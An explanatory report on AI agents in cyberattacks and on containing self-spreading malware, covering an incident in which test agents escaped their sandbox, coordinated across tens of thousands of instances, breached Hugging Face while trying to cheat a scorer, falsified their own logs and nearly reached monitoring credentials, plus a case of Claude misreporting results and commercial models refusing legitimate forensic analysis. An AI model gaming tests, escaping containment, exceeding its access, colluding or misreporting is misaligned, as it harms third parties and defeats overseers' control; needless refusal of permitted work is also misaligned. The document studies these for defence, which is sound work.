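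News coverage differed over how much this proved. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack with no human involved at any stage, but the Google statement he quotes covers only finding and exploiting the flaw. Scripts for later stages, such as guessing passwords and keeping control of a website, were on the same server, but that does not show that AI ran them. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not tie the stolen data to any attack the system had written, or say how many organisations it had affected. A comment on the server called the system a "pilot".

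Google's own forecast also supports the narrower reading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in another three to six months. Google's announcement, which promoted one of its security products, was nonetheless titled *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

exploit_agent attacked websites from its operator's server, so the model's reasoning never took place on a victim's machine, and the system is not a worm. An antivirus scanner on the victim's web server could find only what the attack left there. Patching still closed the flaw, but website owners had less time to install each patch, because its release prompted the system to target machines that did not yet have it.

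Other attackers have adopted ready-made frameworks that coordinate several AI agents. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of these, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Google's researchers say such frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. Defenders can use those traces now, but Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier.

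### Intrusions with little to scan

AI has so far made little difference to how attackers get in. Google's researchers found that the new frameworks relied on stolen login details and unpatched systems, as human intruders do. Attackers can get in either way without a malicious file, so a scanner may have nothing to check.

In one case from Google's May report, criminals had found a flaw, probably with an AI model's help, that let them skip the second login step in a popular administration tool. They still needed a valid password for the first step. With one, they would have logged in as an ordinary administrator, and a signature for any malware they installed later would not have kept them out.

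Many intrusions mix the two methods. Help Net Security describes a suspected North Korean group that used fake recruiters to persuade employees of cryptocurrency firms to run a supposed diagnostic script. The group then went through the firms' code repositories. It named its access keys after Microsoft's Copilot assistant to make them look routine, and changed a coding assistant's settings so that starting the assistant would download a backdoor. A scanner might catch the backdoor, but the attackers would still have the access keys after it was removed.

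Sally Vincent, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that monitoring behaviour can still expose an intruder who uses valid passwords and legitimate tools. Signs include a tool the employee does not normally use, unusual access to data or a sudden rise in activity. Exabeam sells this kind of monitoring, but the argument is sound, because an intruder with an employee's password has the same permissions but won't necessarily behave like the employee. However, employees also change their habits, and each change may cause a false positive.

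Even when an attack involves a file, a signature made from that file may be useless. Google's researchers say that the new frameworks have models write malicious code for a single use. Criminals could already produce new versions of their malware quickly. For example, FunkSec's developer compiled at least seven within six days in January 2025.

But defenders can sometimes detect malware even when its fingerprint is new. The FunkSec variants shared most of their code, and Cortex XDR could detect the similar methods they all used to switch off Windows Defender and delete backup copies. Recipe Lister, by contrast, was the same file in more than 50 organisations, so a signature taken from the first could have protected the rest. The share of malicious files that appear on only one machine therefore measures how often exact fingerprints fail, not how often a whole product fails.

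### High test scores and frequent intrusions

Independent laboratories regularly test antivirus products on recent malware, and the leading products stop nearly all of it. Organisations that use those products still suffer intrusions, partly because even a small failure rate matters when there are many attempts. If a product blocks 99.9% of malicious files and a company's employees receive 4,000 such files in a year, four will get through on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that none will get through is only about 2%.

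Tests of this kind also leave out attacks that involve no malicious file. If a company faced 100 serious break-in attempts, 50 with malware and 50 with stolen passwords, a product that stops 98% of malware would block 49 of the 50 malware attempts. If nothing else stood in the way, all 50 password attempts would succeed, and the company would suffer 51 intrusions even though the product's 98% score was accurate.

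In that example, 50 of the 51 successful intrusions (98%) began without malware, compared with half of the attempts. A high share of intrusions without malware can therefore be partly a result of good antivirus software, which blocks most of the attempts that use malware. That share is poor evidence that the software is useless, and a company that uninstalled it would soon have more malware intrusions. A better scanner, however, could prevent at most one of the 51 intrusions, because only one began with malware.

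Test results also depend on the choice of samples. A laboratory can test only malware it has obtained, which others may have obtained too, so malware written for one victim is unlikely to be included. The samples in an ordinary test also do not change in response to the product, whereas the AI agents in Yuan and colleagues' trial revised each program after an alarm. A product can therefore score highly on existing malware and still miss a large share of the malware that someone has adapted to evade it.

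Self-directed malware could widen both gaps. To measure how well a product protects against it, a laboratory would have to run such malware on a network with working defences, let it make mistakes and try again, and count how many machines it reached before someone stopped it. The percentage of files blocked would be only a small part of the result.

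## Incident reports: AI agents inside real networks

The closest thing to such a trial happened by accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had working security systems and staff to respond to them. The agents failed thousands of times but kept trying for days until they got in.

Two other incidents are partly comparable. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had used its Claude model to carry out most of a hacking campaign. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests.

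### Three ways for an agent to end up in someone else's network

OpenAI describes the first case in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit its models' hacking and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. They escaped through previously unknown flaws in a supporting service.

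They then found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the internet. They used these details, along with flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, to run commands on 41 of its workers, the small isolated systems that do the processing. Within 13 hours of controlling the first worker, they had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and a large number of passwords and keys. Hugging Face staff later published a detailed timeline, which skybrian quotes at length in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The staff found that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets of solutions to hacking tests.

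In the second case, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, people directed Claude. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

In the third case, Anthropic's models reached real organisations because the company had misconfigured its tests. One of the models published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

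### How long the warnings took to register

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its activity records. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model was sorting the company's security alerts, and a combination of them pointed to a break-in. The disclosure mentions no match with known malware.

But the finding did not alert anyone in time. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* reports Hugging Face's admission that nobody had rated it critical enough. The first secrets leaked from a Hugging Face worker at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last action investigators recovered was at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. The agents had about 58 hours, more than four times as long as they needed to gain control of several clusters.

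According to an assessment published by CyberScoop, detection "worked, but too late to stop the loss". Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. That should help, but a lower threshold for alerting staff also means more false positives, and staff may start to ignore the alerts.

OpenAI had earlier warnings and more of them. This timeline combines its account with Hugging Face's:

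| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Had administrator control of a shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' logins and began rebuilding it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
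| 8 July | Reached the internet from the rebuilt service | |
| 11 July | Ran their first commands at Hugging Face | |
| 13 July | Took their last recorded action there | Hugging Face cut network access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
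| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The most instructive is the alert of 27 June. The monitoring tool was right, and staff worked out that the agents were using a shared service to exchange messages, but they decided they did not need to stop the test. A better detector would not have changed that decision, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, which gave the alarming behaviour an innocent explanation.

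OpenAI learned of its own role almost by chance. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, its investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, says his favourite detail is that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up one of OpenAI's server names.

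OpenAI now has software that reads its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The company claims this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in that reasoning. However, it comes from a reconstruction by the company responsible, and the staff who received the June alert did not stop the test. Victims also can't use this method. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but not their reasoning.

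In the espionage case, Anthropic spotted suspicious use of its service in September 2025, spent about ten days mapping the operation, and then notified affected organisations. An AI provider can notice an attack by watching the attacker's account, but only if the attacker uses its service. Some of the tests in which Anthropic's test breaches occurred dated back to April, and the disclosure came at the end of July, so up to four months may have passed before the company knew about the earliest breach.

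### What a scanner could have matched

The Hugging Face attack did involve files. The agents uploaded malicious datasets and installed a small control script on the workers they captured. A fingerprint of that script from the first worker might have helped defenders find the other captured workers. But nobody had seen the script before this attack, and the agents revised their scripts as they went.

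They disguised much of the rest. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, investigators who searched the logs for plain-text passwords and keys found only a quarter of what they recovered from the same logs after working out the disguise.

Blocking known bad addresses would not have helped much either, because the agents sent commands and results through ordinary public websites. A company that blocked all those sites would also block much of its employees' work.

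Most of the agents' movement inside Hugging Face relied on identity, meaning the passwords, keys and permissions that control access to systems. An old configuration mistake had given one shared account far too much power. Once the agents had its key, they could act as administrators in several clusters. As in other intrusions without malware, there was nothing for a scanner to detect.

Behavioural detection had more evidence to use. Elastic, which sells security software, reviewed the stages of the attack and concluded that its existing rules cover each type of behaviour, though it made this comparison afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Its product was also the hardest to evade in the trial by Yuan and colleagues. Hugging Face's systems had raised alerts too, and the problem was deciding what they meant.

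The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, notes that none of the agents' early probes would have prompted an investigation on its own. Hugging Face's staff recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which had led nowhere, and the few successful ones were hidden among the failures. This partly reverses the argument that failed attempts expose an attacker, because although a few failures are suspicious, thousands of small ones can keep defenders busy while another attempt succeeds.

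According to Anthropic, the GTG-1002 attackers relied mostly on publicly available security tools instead of their own malware. Antivirus products can recognise many of these tools, but companies also use the same tools to test their own defences.

The malicious package from Anthropic's tests was the best suited to signature detection, even though a capable model produced it. Systems that install the same version of a package receive the same files, so a signature made from a sample on one of the 15 systems could have identified the package on the others.

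### Agents that shared what they learned

The best account of the agents' cooperation is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents.

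OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks and did not intend them to have any contact. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and on 8 July one of them began leaving messages in a shared service. More than 50 agents joined in within a few hours. Eventually about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

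OpenAI's figures support the explanation that the agents came together because they faced impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the longer OpenAI let them work.

The agents soon divided up the work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and other agents split these up and passed parts on. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also agreed on signals for claiming a job, objecting to a plan or calling a halt. Removing the coordinator would probably have slowed the group without stopping it, since other agents sent about 90% of the assignments.

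Some agents ran experiments that might ruin their own score because the results would be useful to the group. Malware instances that took similar risks for their group could probe a detector even if some of them were caught. But these agents were risking a test score, and no one has shown that they would also have risked discovery by a security team.

The agents also adapted to obstacles at Hugging Face. They often worked in temporary environments that started from scratch, so they repeatedly had to rebuild their tools. They switched to other channels when one stopped working and returned to leads they had abandoned. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes the agent as rebuilding its access whenever defenders closed one path.

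Accounts differ over what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face staff, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), saw the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test and believed the agents expected to find its solutions there. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

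Their reading fits the order of events better. Greenblatt (2026) reports in his summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents had a universal way to cheat within four hours but held back from using it because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. If so, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face partly because of a mistaken belief, and the company could hardly have predicted that it would become a target.

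Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. This may have made it harder to notice than malware that destroys files or demands a ransom.

The agents also researched ways to mislead the scorer by falsifying the logs of their own actions, which affects how far defenders can trust their records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records they evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small-scale. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its scorers and monitors, though the two statements may refer to different logs. Either way, the attempts support the Toronto researchers' decision not to trust their worm's own record.

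### Two clean-ups, one of which failed

OpenAI's first clean-up was reasonable by ordinary standards. On 5 and 6 July it removed the service the agents had taken over, cancelled the logins they had used, blocked the flaws it had found and put a new version online. Less than two days later, the agents reached the internet again through a different flaw, and they soon had a new message board.

This happened partly because OpenAI had cleaned the machine but not changed the model. Some of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings or using improvised ways to communicate. These agents looked for another flaw themselves, which a fixed program would have needed its author to do.

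The second failure came from files the agents had left on the shared service. On 13 July they stole a key that let them create administrator logins for the service. On 19 July agents running on another OpenAI model found the key and code for using it in those files, and regained administrator access without repeating the original break-in. OpenAI points out that they did not need to keep a program hidden on the system, because they could create a new login whenever they wanted one. A malware scan would therefore not have removed their access.

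Hugging Face's clean-up seems to have held. It closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen passwords and keys, then began replacing others as a precaution. But the attack may already have been running out of attackers. The noze summary gives the number of recovered actions for each day:

| Date | Actions recovered |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
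| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 UTC | 1,130 |

Activity halved between 11 and 12 July, before Hugging Face cut the connection. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July but could not determine why. If OpenAI's test system ended them on schedule, Hugging Face removed only the agents that were left. The case is therefore weak evidence that the same measures would have stopped the full group of 700 agents.

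OpenAI was finally able to end the activity because it controlled the models. On 20 July its staff shut down six systems the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. They also blocked the test from running and cut the research environment off from the internet. By 23 July they believed they had shut down everything running the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version.

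OpenAI took nine days to find the last of the models, even though it owned the hardware and knew which models to look for. Defenders would not have that advantage against a worm that ran its own model on captured machines.

The agents also came close to interfering with the alarm system. On 19 July, about two and a half hours after the monitoring tool raised its alert, they read 956 stored secrets, including login details for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring. If they had read those details before the alert and known how to use them, they might have stopped it from arriving.

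Anthropic stopped the use of its model in the GTG-1002 campaign by banning the attackers' accounts as it found them, but the attackers could still switch to another model. Ending the test would not have contained the package in Anthropic's own tests, because people can keep installing a published package until someone withdraws it, and each machine that has already run it needs to be checked.

### Investigating with a model that refuses to help

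Hugging Face's investigators needed AI to keep up with the volume of evidence. They first gave the attack logs to commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what they estimate would usually have taken days. They ran it on their own servers, which kept the stolen passwords in the logs away from outside companies.

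Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. But Hugging Face is an AI company with plenty of hardware and expertise, and a small firm may have to rely on a security company instead.

The evidence was also confusing because, according to the SANS Institute, the logs were full of the agents' remarks to themselves and test code that looked like dangerous malware. The institute recommends rebuilding machines from clean copies instead of trying to reconstruct every step, because some may never have happened. Claude caused a similar problem for its operators in the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

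### Who wrote the reports

Companies with an interest in the outcome supplied nearly all of this evidence. Hugging Face was the victim, and OpenAI had to explain how it had let the attack happen. Their accounts agree on most points, but the two companies had shared information before publishing them.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was more independent, but OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential information. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they explicitly note. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They needed this access because the records were far too long for people to read. They warn that the AI agents that did much of the reading were often unreliable, so their counts are estimates.

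GTG-1002 is harder to check. Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no file fingerprints, network addresses or other technical traces that defenders could look for in their own records. Some also doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed, and Anthropic is the only source for the 80 to 90% figure. An AI company has mixed incentives in publishing such a report, which is embarrassing but also advertises how capable its model is.

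The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, so the three described here are a small selection even of the known ones. Intrusions that nobody noticed are missing altogether, so these three can't be used to estimate what share of intrusions by AI agents defenders detect. Noisy attacks are also more likely to be noticed and reported. The Hugging Face agents took thousands of actions in a few days against a company that used AI to sort its alerts. An agent that took ten careful actions a day against a less watchful company might never appear in a report.

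The agents' methods were familiar, which is more encouraging. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, but its techniques were not. Hugging Face's staff likewise thought that a capable person could have found and used the same weaknesses. Limiting each account's permissions and frequently replacing keys would have hindered the agents, as it would hinder people. However, OpenAI's agents did find some previously unknown flaws, which defenders could not have patched in advance.

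None of the three incidents involved a self-sustaining worm. GTG-1002 depended on people and on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's package ran on 15 systems but did not copy a model to them. At Hugging Face, the number of attackers grew because OpenAI launched more agents, which found the message board and joined in. The noze summary describes programs on 11 of Hugging Face's servers that restarted themselves after removal. These programs had no model of their own and carried out commands from agents elsewhere, so they could not have planned anything new without that connection.

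## Models of spread: how fast and how far containment must reach

No incident so far shows how a self-directed worm would spread through many organisations at once, so the best available estimates come from epidemic models, simulations and measurements of older worms. They suggest that even a slow worm could be very hard to eliminate if it can reinfect machines that defenders have cleaned.

### New infections per infected machine

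The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections each infected machine causes before someone cleans it. An outbreak grows if R is above 1, because each round of infections is larger than the last, and dies out if R is below 1.

If each copy of a worm attacks two machines a day, with a 0.4 chance of success each time, and defenders take five days to remove a copy, R is 2 × 0.4 × 5 = 4. One infected machine leads to 4 more, then 16, then 64. If defenders remove every copy after one day, R is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, and the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of five machines, including the first.

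The break-even point is 30 hours (1.25 days), since 2 × 0.4 × 1.25 = 1. Defenders have to notice the copy, decide that it is serious and cut it off within that time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had about 58 hours, and a delay that long would give the imaginary worm an R of about 1.9.

The same formula shows roughly how much an imperfect antivirus product helps. Suppose a product blocks half of the worm's attacks, so the chance of success falls to 0.2. If removal still takes five days, R is 2. Without the product, but with copies removed after two days, R is 1.6. Either measure alone would not stop the outbreak, but together they reduce R to 2 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, and the outbreak ends.

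This assumes the product has a fresh chance of catching the worm at every machine. If a version that gets past the product once can get past it everywhere, the product hardly lowers R. An organisation that runs the same product on every machine is more exposed to this than one that uses several.

### Immunity and reinfection

R describes the start of an outbreak, when almost every machine a copy attacks is still uninfected. Later, more attacks fall on machines that already have the worm. The outbreak's course then depends on whether a cleaned machine can be reinfected.

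One standard model assumes that cleaning and patching make a machine immune, so the worm eventually runs out of targets. With an R of 4, the outbreak starts to shrink once three-quarters of the machines have been infected, because each copy then causes only 4 × ¼ = 1 new infection. The share of machines infected at some point, z, satisfies the equation z = 1 − e^(−Rz). For an R of 4, z is 98%, so immunity ends the outbreak only after the worm has infected almost every machine.

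The other model assumes that a cleaned machine is as vulnerable as before. If a share i of the machines is infected, that share of each copy's attacks hits machines that are already infected, so each copy causes R × (1 − i) new infections. The outbreak stops growing when this number falls to 1, at i = 1 − 1/R. With an R of 4, infection levels off at 75% of machines.

On a network of 1,000 machines, that means 750 are infected at any time. Defenders would clean 150 a day and the worm would infect another 150, so the number infected would not fall. Every week they would do more cleaning than the whole outbreak requires in the immunity model.

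| R | Ever infected, with immunity | Infected at the peak, with immunity | Permanently infected, with reinfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 6% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 15% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 40% | 75% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 62% | 88% |

Whether cleaned machines can be reinfected matters more than how fast a single copy spreads. A worm that is ten times slower has the same R if defenders take ten times as long to remove it, and with reinfection it settles at the same level. Even a worm with an R of 8 eventually disappears if cleaned machines become immune, whereas a worm with an R of 2 still infects half of the network if they don't, until defenders change their approach. Speed still determines how much harm the worm does before anyone reacts, which may be all that matters if it destroys files immediately.

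The 75% figure may be too low for copies that cooperate. In the model, copies choose targets at random, so at that level they waste three-quarters of their attacks on machines already infected. The instances in Guan and colleagues' experiment could recognise infected machines and skip them. Copies that did this during a clean-up would quickly find the machines defenders had just restored.

### Code Red and the limits of restarting

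Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web-server software in 2001, was nearly a natural experiment on immunity. Moore, Shannon and Brown (*Code-Red*, 2002) traced its spread by recording connection attempts to large blocks of unused internet addresses. On 19 July the worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, although Microsoft had released a patch more than three weeks earlier.

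The worm existed only in a machine's memory, so restarting the machine removed it. But the flaw remained, and the worm could reinfect the machine as soon as it was back online. So many infected computers were scanning for targets that some machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch.

Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at midnight and start again the following month. On 1 August it infected about 275,000 computers, roughly a quarter fewer than in the first outbreak. Moore and colleagues think patching explains the difference. Each patched machine was one fewer target for the second outbreak, while restarting an infected computer had given it no lasting protection.

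A patch worked this well because Code Red could infect a machine only through the flaw that the patch fixed. A self-directed worm might return with a stolen password or through another flaw, and its spread would then be closer to the reinfection model. For example, in the accidental run of the Toronto experiment, the instance that survived the clean-up still had working administrator passwords.

Still, cleaning can stop an outbreak without making machines completely immune. Suppose repairs cut the imaginary worm's chance of success against a cleaned machine from 0.4 to 0.08. Among cleaned machines R is then 2 × 0.08 × 5 = 0.8, so the outbreak dies out once most machines have been repaired. The crucial unknown is how many usable ways in remain after defenders close the one they know about. The Toronto experiment did not measure this, because nobody repaired the machines during the main runs.

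Reinfection is also a reason to avoid cleaning machines one at a time. Cohen called this problem "infinite tail chasing" in 1987. He thought removal would probably fail on a system that kept running normally, unless the removal program spread faster than the virus. He proposed isolating some of the users and cleaning everything they had while everyone else kept working.

### Ten minutes, fourteen hours, five days

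Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread much faster than Code Red. It began shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It reached at least 75,000 machines and disrupted flights and cash machines, though it did nothing except spread.

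Code Red spread more slowly than Slammer because it had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. Slammer's whole program was 376 bytes long and fitted in a single packet, the unit in which data travels over the internet, so a copy could send packets as fast as its network connection allowed without waiting for replies.

| Worm | Early growth | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | Over 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes |
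| Code Red, 2001 | Doubled about every 37 minutes | 359,000 machines in under 14 hours |
| Toronto worm, 2026 | Roughly linear | Half of a 33-machine network in about 5 days |

Many network operators began blocking Slammer within an hour. Blocking reduced traffic but did not limit infections, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could stop a worm this fast. They also noted that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped searching for new targets after ten minutes and lain dormant. Defenders might then have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

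The Toronto worm leaves people more time to respond. Its growth was linear, so it has no fixed doubling time, and fitting an exponential curve to it would give a meaningless forecast. The experiment also doesn't provide an estimate of R, because nobody was removing copies.

A slow worm also defeats some defences designed for fast ones. One proposal from the early 2000s was to limit how often each computer could contact new machines. This could have slowed a worm like Code Red by up to a factor of ten, with little effect on most users. But a worm that contacted only a few new machines a day would never reach the limit. If it also survived longer by drawing less attention, its R could be as high as a fast worm's. For example, if each copy attacked one machine every two days, succeeded in 40% of its attacks and went unnoticed for 20 days, R would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 4.

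### How quickly a block must take effect

The time defenders have also depends on whether one block can stop every copy. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among about 4.3 billion possible internet addresses. Each copy tried ten random addresses a second. They compared address blocking, which rejects all traffic from machines on a list of infected ones, with content blocking, which rejects any traffic containing the worm's signature.

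The researchers began with an ideal case in which every machine on the internet applied each block at the same moment. A defence passed if it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines over 24 hours, with 95% certainty. They required this certainty instead of using average results because some outbreaks spread faster early on by chance. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80% in about one in 20 runs.

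Address blocking worked only if it took effect within 20 minutes of each infection. About one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so a copy trying ten addresses a second found one roughly every 20 minutes. If defenders blocked a copy sooner than that, it infected fewer than one other machine on average, so R was below 1.

Content blocking could wait two hours after the first infection, six times as long as address blocking could. One signature stopped every copy at once, including those nobody had found, whereas address blocking had to respond to each new infection separately.

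If the worm rewrote itself so that every copy needed its own signature, content blocking would do no better than address blocking, according to a footnote in *Internet Quarantine*. In this simulation, defenders would have 20 minutes instead of two hours, and would have to meet that deadline again for every infected machine. Even two hours would be tight for antivirus vendors, who can take hours to issue a signature, according to the NIST guide.

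Faster worms leave less time to respond. If each copy tried 100 addresses a second, keeping infections to 10% required address blocking within 3 minutes or content blocking within 18 minutes. (A later passage in the paper gives the same 18 minutes for a limit of 1%.) At 1,000 addresses a second, even content blocking had to take effect within 2 minutes.

These deadlines are somewhat strict for Code Red itself. At the simulated rate, infections would at first double about every 14 minutes, but researchers measured 37 minutes. On the other hand, no real system could deliver a block to the whole internet at once.

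Defenders have much more time to contain a slow worm. Against the imaginary worm that infects 0.8 machines a day, they would have 30 hours to block each infected machine, even if every copy needed its own signature. Disconnecting machines individually, which was hopeless against Slammer, might therefore work. But defenders would need to recognise nearly all the infected machines without signatures, for example by their behaviour or their connection to a model.

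### How many networks must take part

*Internet Quarantine* also tested what happens when only some networks block the worm. It used a map of the internet from the day of the Code Red outbreak, with more than 11,000 separately run networks. The participating networks used content blocking that took effect after two hours, which had been quick enough in the ideal case.

When three-quarters of these networks filtered traffic for their customers, the worm still infected over 25% of the vulnerable machines in a day. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%. Filters at large providers are so effective because these providers carry traffic for other networks. Filters at the ten largest alone covered about 88% of the routes between vulnerable machines, compared with about 75% for filters in three-quarters of all networks.

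Against the worm that tried 100 addresses a second, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, however fast they reacted. Their filters missed about 1% of the routes between vulnerable machines. A copy that would find a vulnerable machine every two minutes without filters could still find one about every three hours through those routes. Nothing in the simulation removed copies from infected machines, so each had a long time to spread through these small gaps.

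These figures do not apply directly to a self-directed worm. The simulated worm chose internet addresses at random, while an intelligent one might spend most of its time inside a single company, where its traffic would not pass through an internet provider. Much internet traffic is also now encrypted, which limits what providers can match against a signature.

The result about gaps is more general. Code Red mainly infected the computers of home users and small businesses, which are less likely to have anyone watching for intruders. A company that monitors most of its machines very well may have a similar gap if nobody looks after a few old servers. If the worm can survive on those servers, it can keep attacking the other machines.

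### Limiting who can share with whom

Blocking a worm after it appears requires someone to find it first. Cohen looked for protection that would work even if nobody did. He identified three properties that together let a virus reach an entire system:

1. *Sharing.* Information can pass from one user to another.
2. *Onward travel.* If information can pass from A to B and from B to C, it can get from A to C, whether or not B intends this.
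3. *General interpretation.* A user can run any information received as a program.

Removing any one of them limits the virus. Without sharing, it cannot spread beyond its first victim, and Cohen concluded that complete isolation was the only provably safe policy. But isolation prevents people from benefiting from one another's work. A system that cannot run new programs may suit a fixed database or a simple mail service, but not an organisation that develops software. Cohen therefore considered limiting onward spread the most promising approach.

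The simplest way to limit spread is to divide users into groups that exchange nothing with each other, so that an infection stays within its group. Military systems were meant to do this by showing each user only the information needed for a particular job, but Cohen noted that some users belonged to several groups, and a virus could cross between groups through them.

He also proposed counting how many times information had passed between users and refusing anything above a set limit. With a limit of one, a user can accept a file from a colleague without worrying about whom the colleague trusts, because nothing the colleague received from others can travel further. A more flexible version keeps a list of everyone who has influenced a file. A system might accept a program only if both its author and a designated reviewer were on the list.

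These restrictions become a burden over time. Tracking exactly which information influenced which file is NP-complete, so a practical system has to overestimate. It treats a file as suspect if it might contain something from an untrusted source, along with everything made from that file. Cohen showed that such a system gradually blocks more legitimate sharing and moves towards isolation. Zha and Wang's defence for AI assistants marks files in a similar way and may face the same difficulty.

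### Segmentation and zero trust

Two modern practices apply Cohen's idea to networks. Segmentation limits sharing by dividing a network so that each machine can reach only the few others it needs. Zero trust checks every access request anew, even if it comes from inside the network or from someone who logged in earlier. This limits onward spread, because malware that controls one machine no longer gets automatic access to the machines that trusted it.

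Epidemic theory supports limiting connections. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, by Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie, analyses the immunity model on networks where each machine can infect only its neighbours. An outbreak that starts small stays small if the ratio of the cleaning rate to the infection rate is larger than the network's spectral radius, which measures how well connected the network is.

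For a group of machines that can all reach each other, the spectral radius is one less than the number of machines. It is 999 for a flat network of 1,000 machines, but only 19 if defenders divide them into separate segments of 20. Central machines raise the spectral radius. If 100 computers connect only to the same server, the average machine has about two connections, but the spectral radius is 10. The server deserves the most protection because the outbreak depends on it far more than on any other machine.

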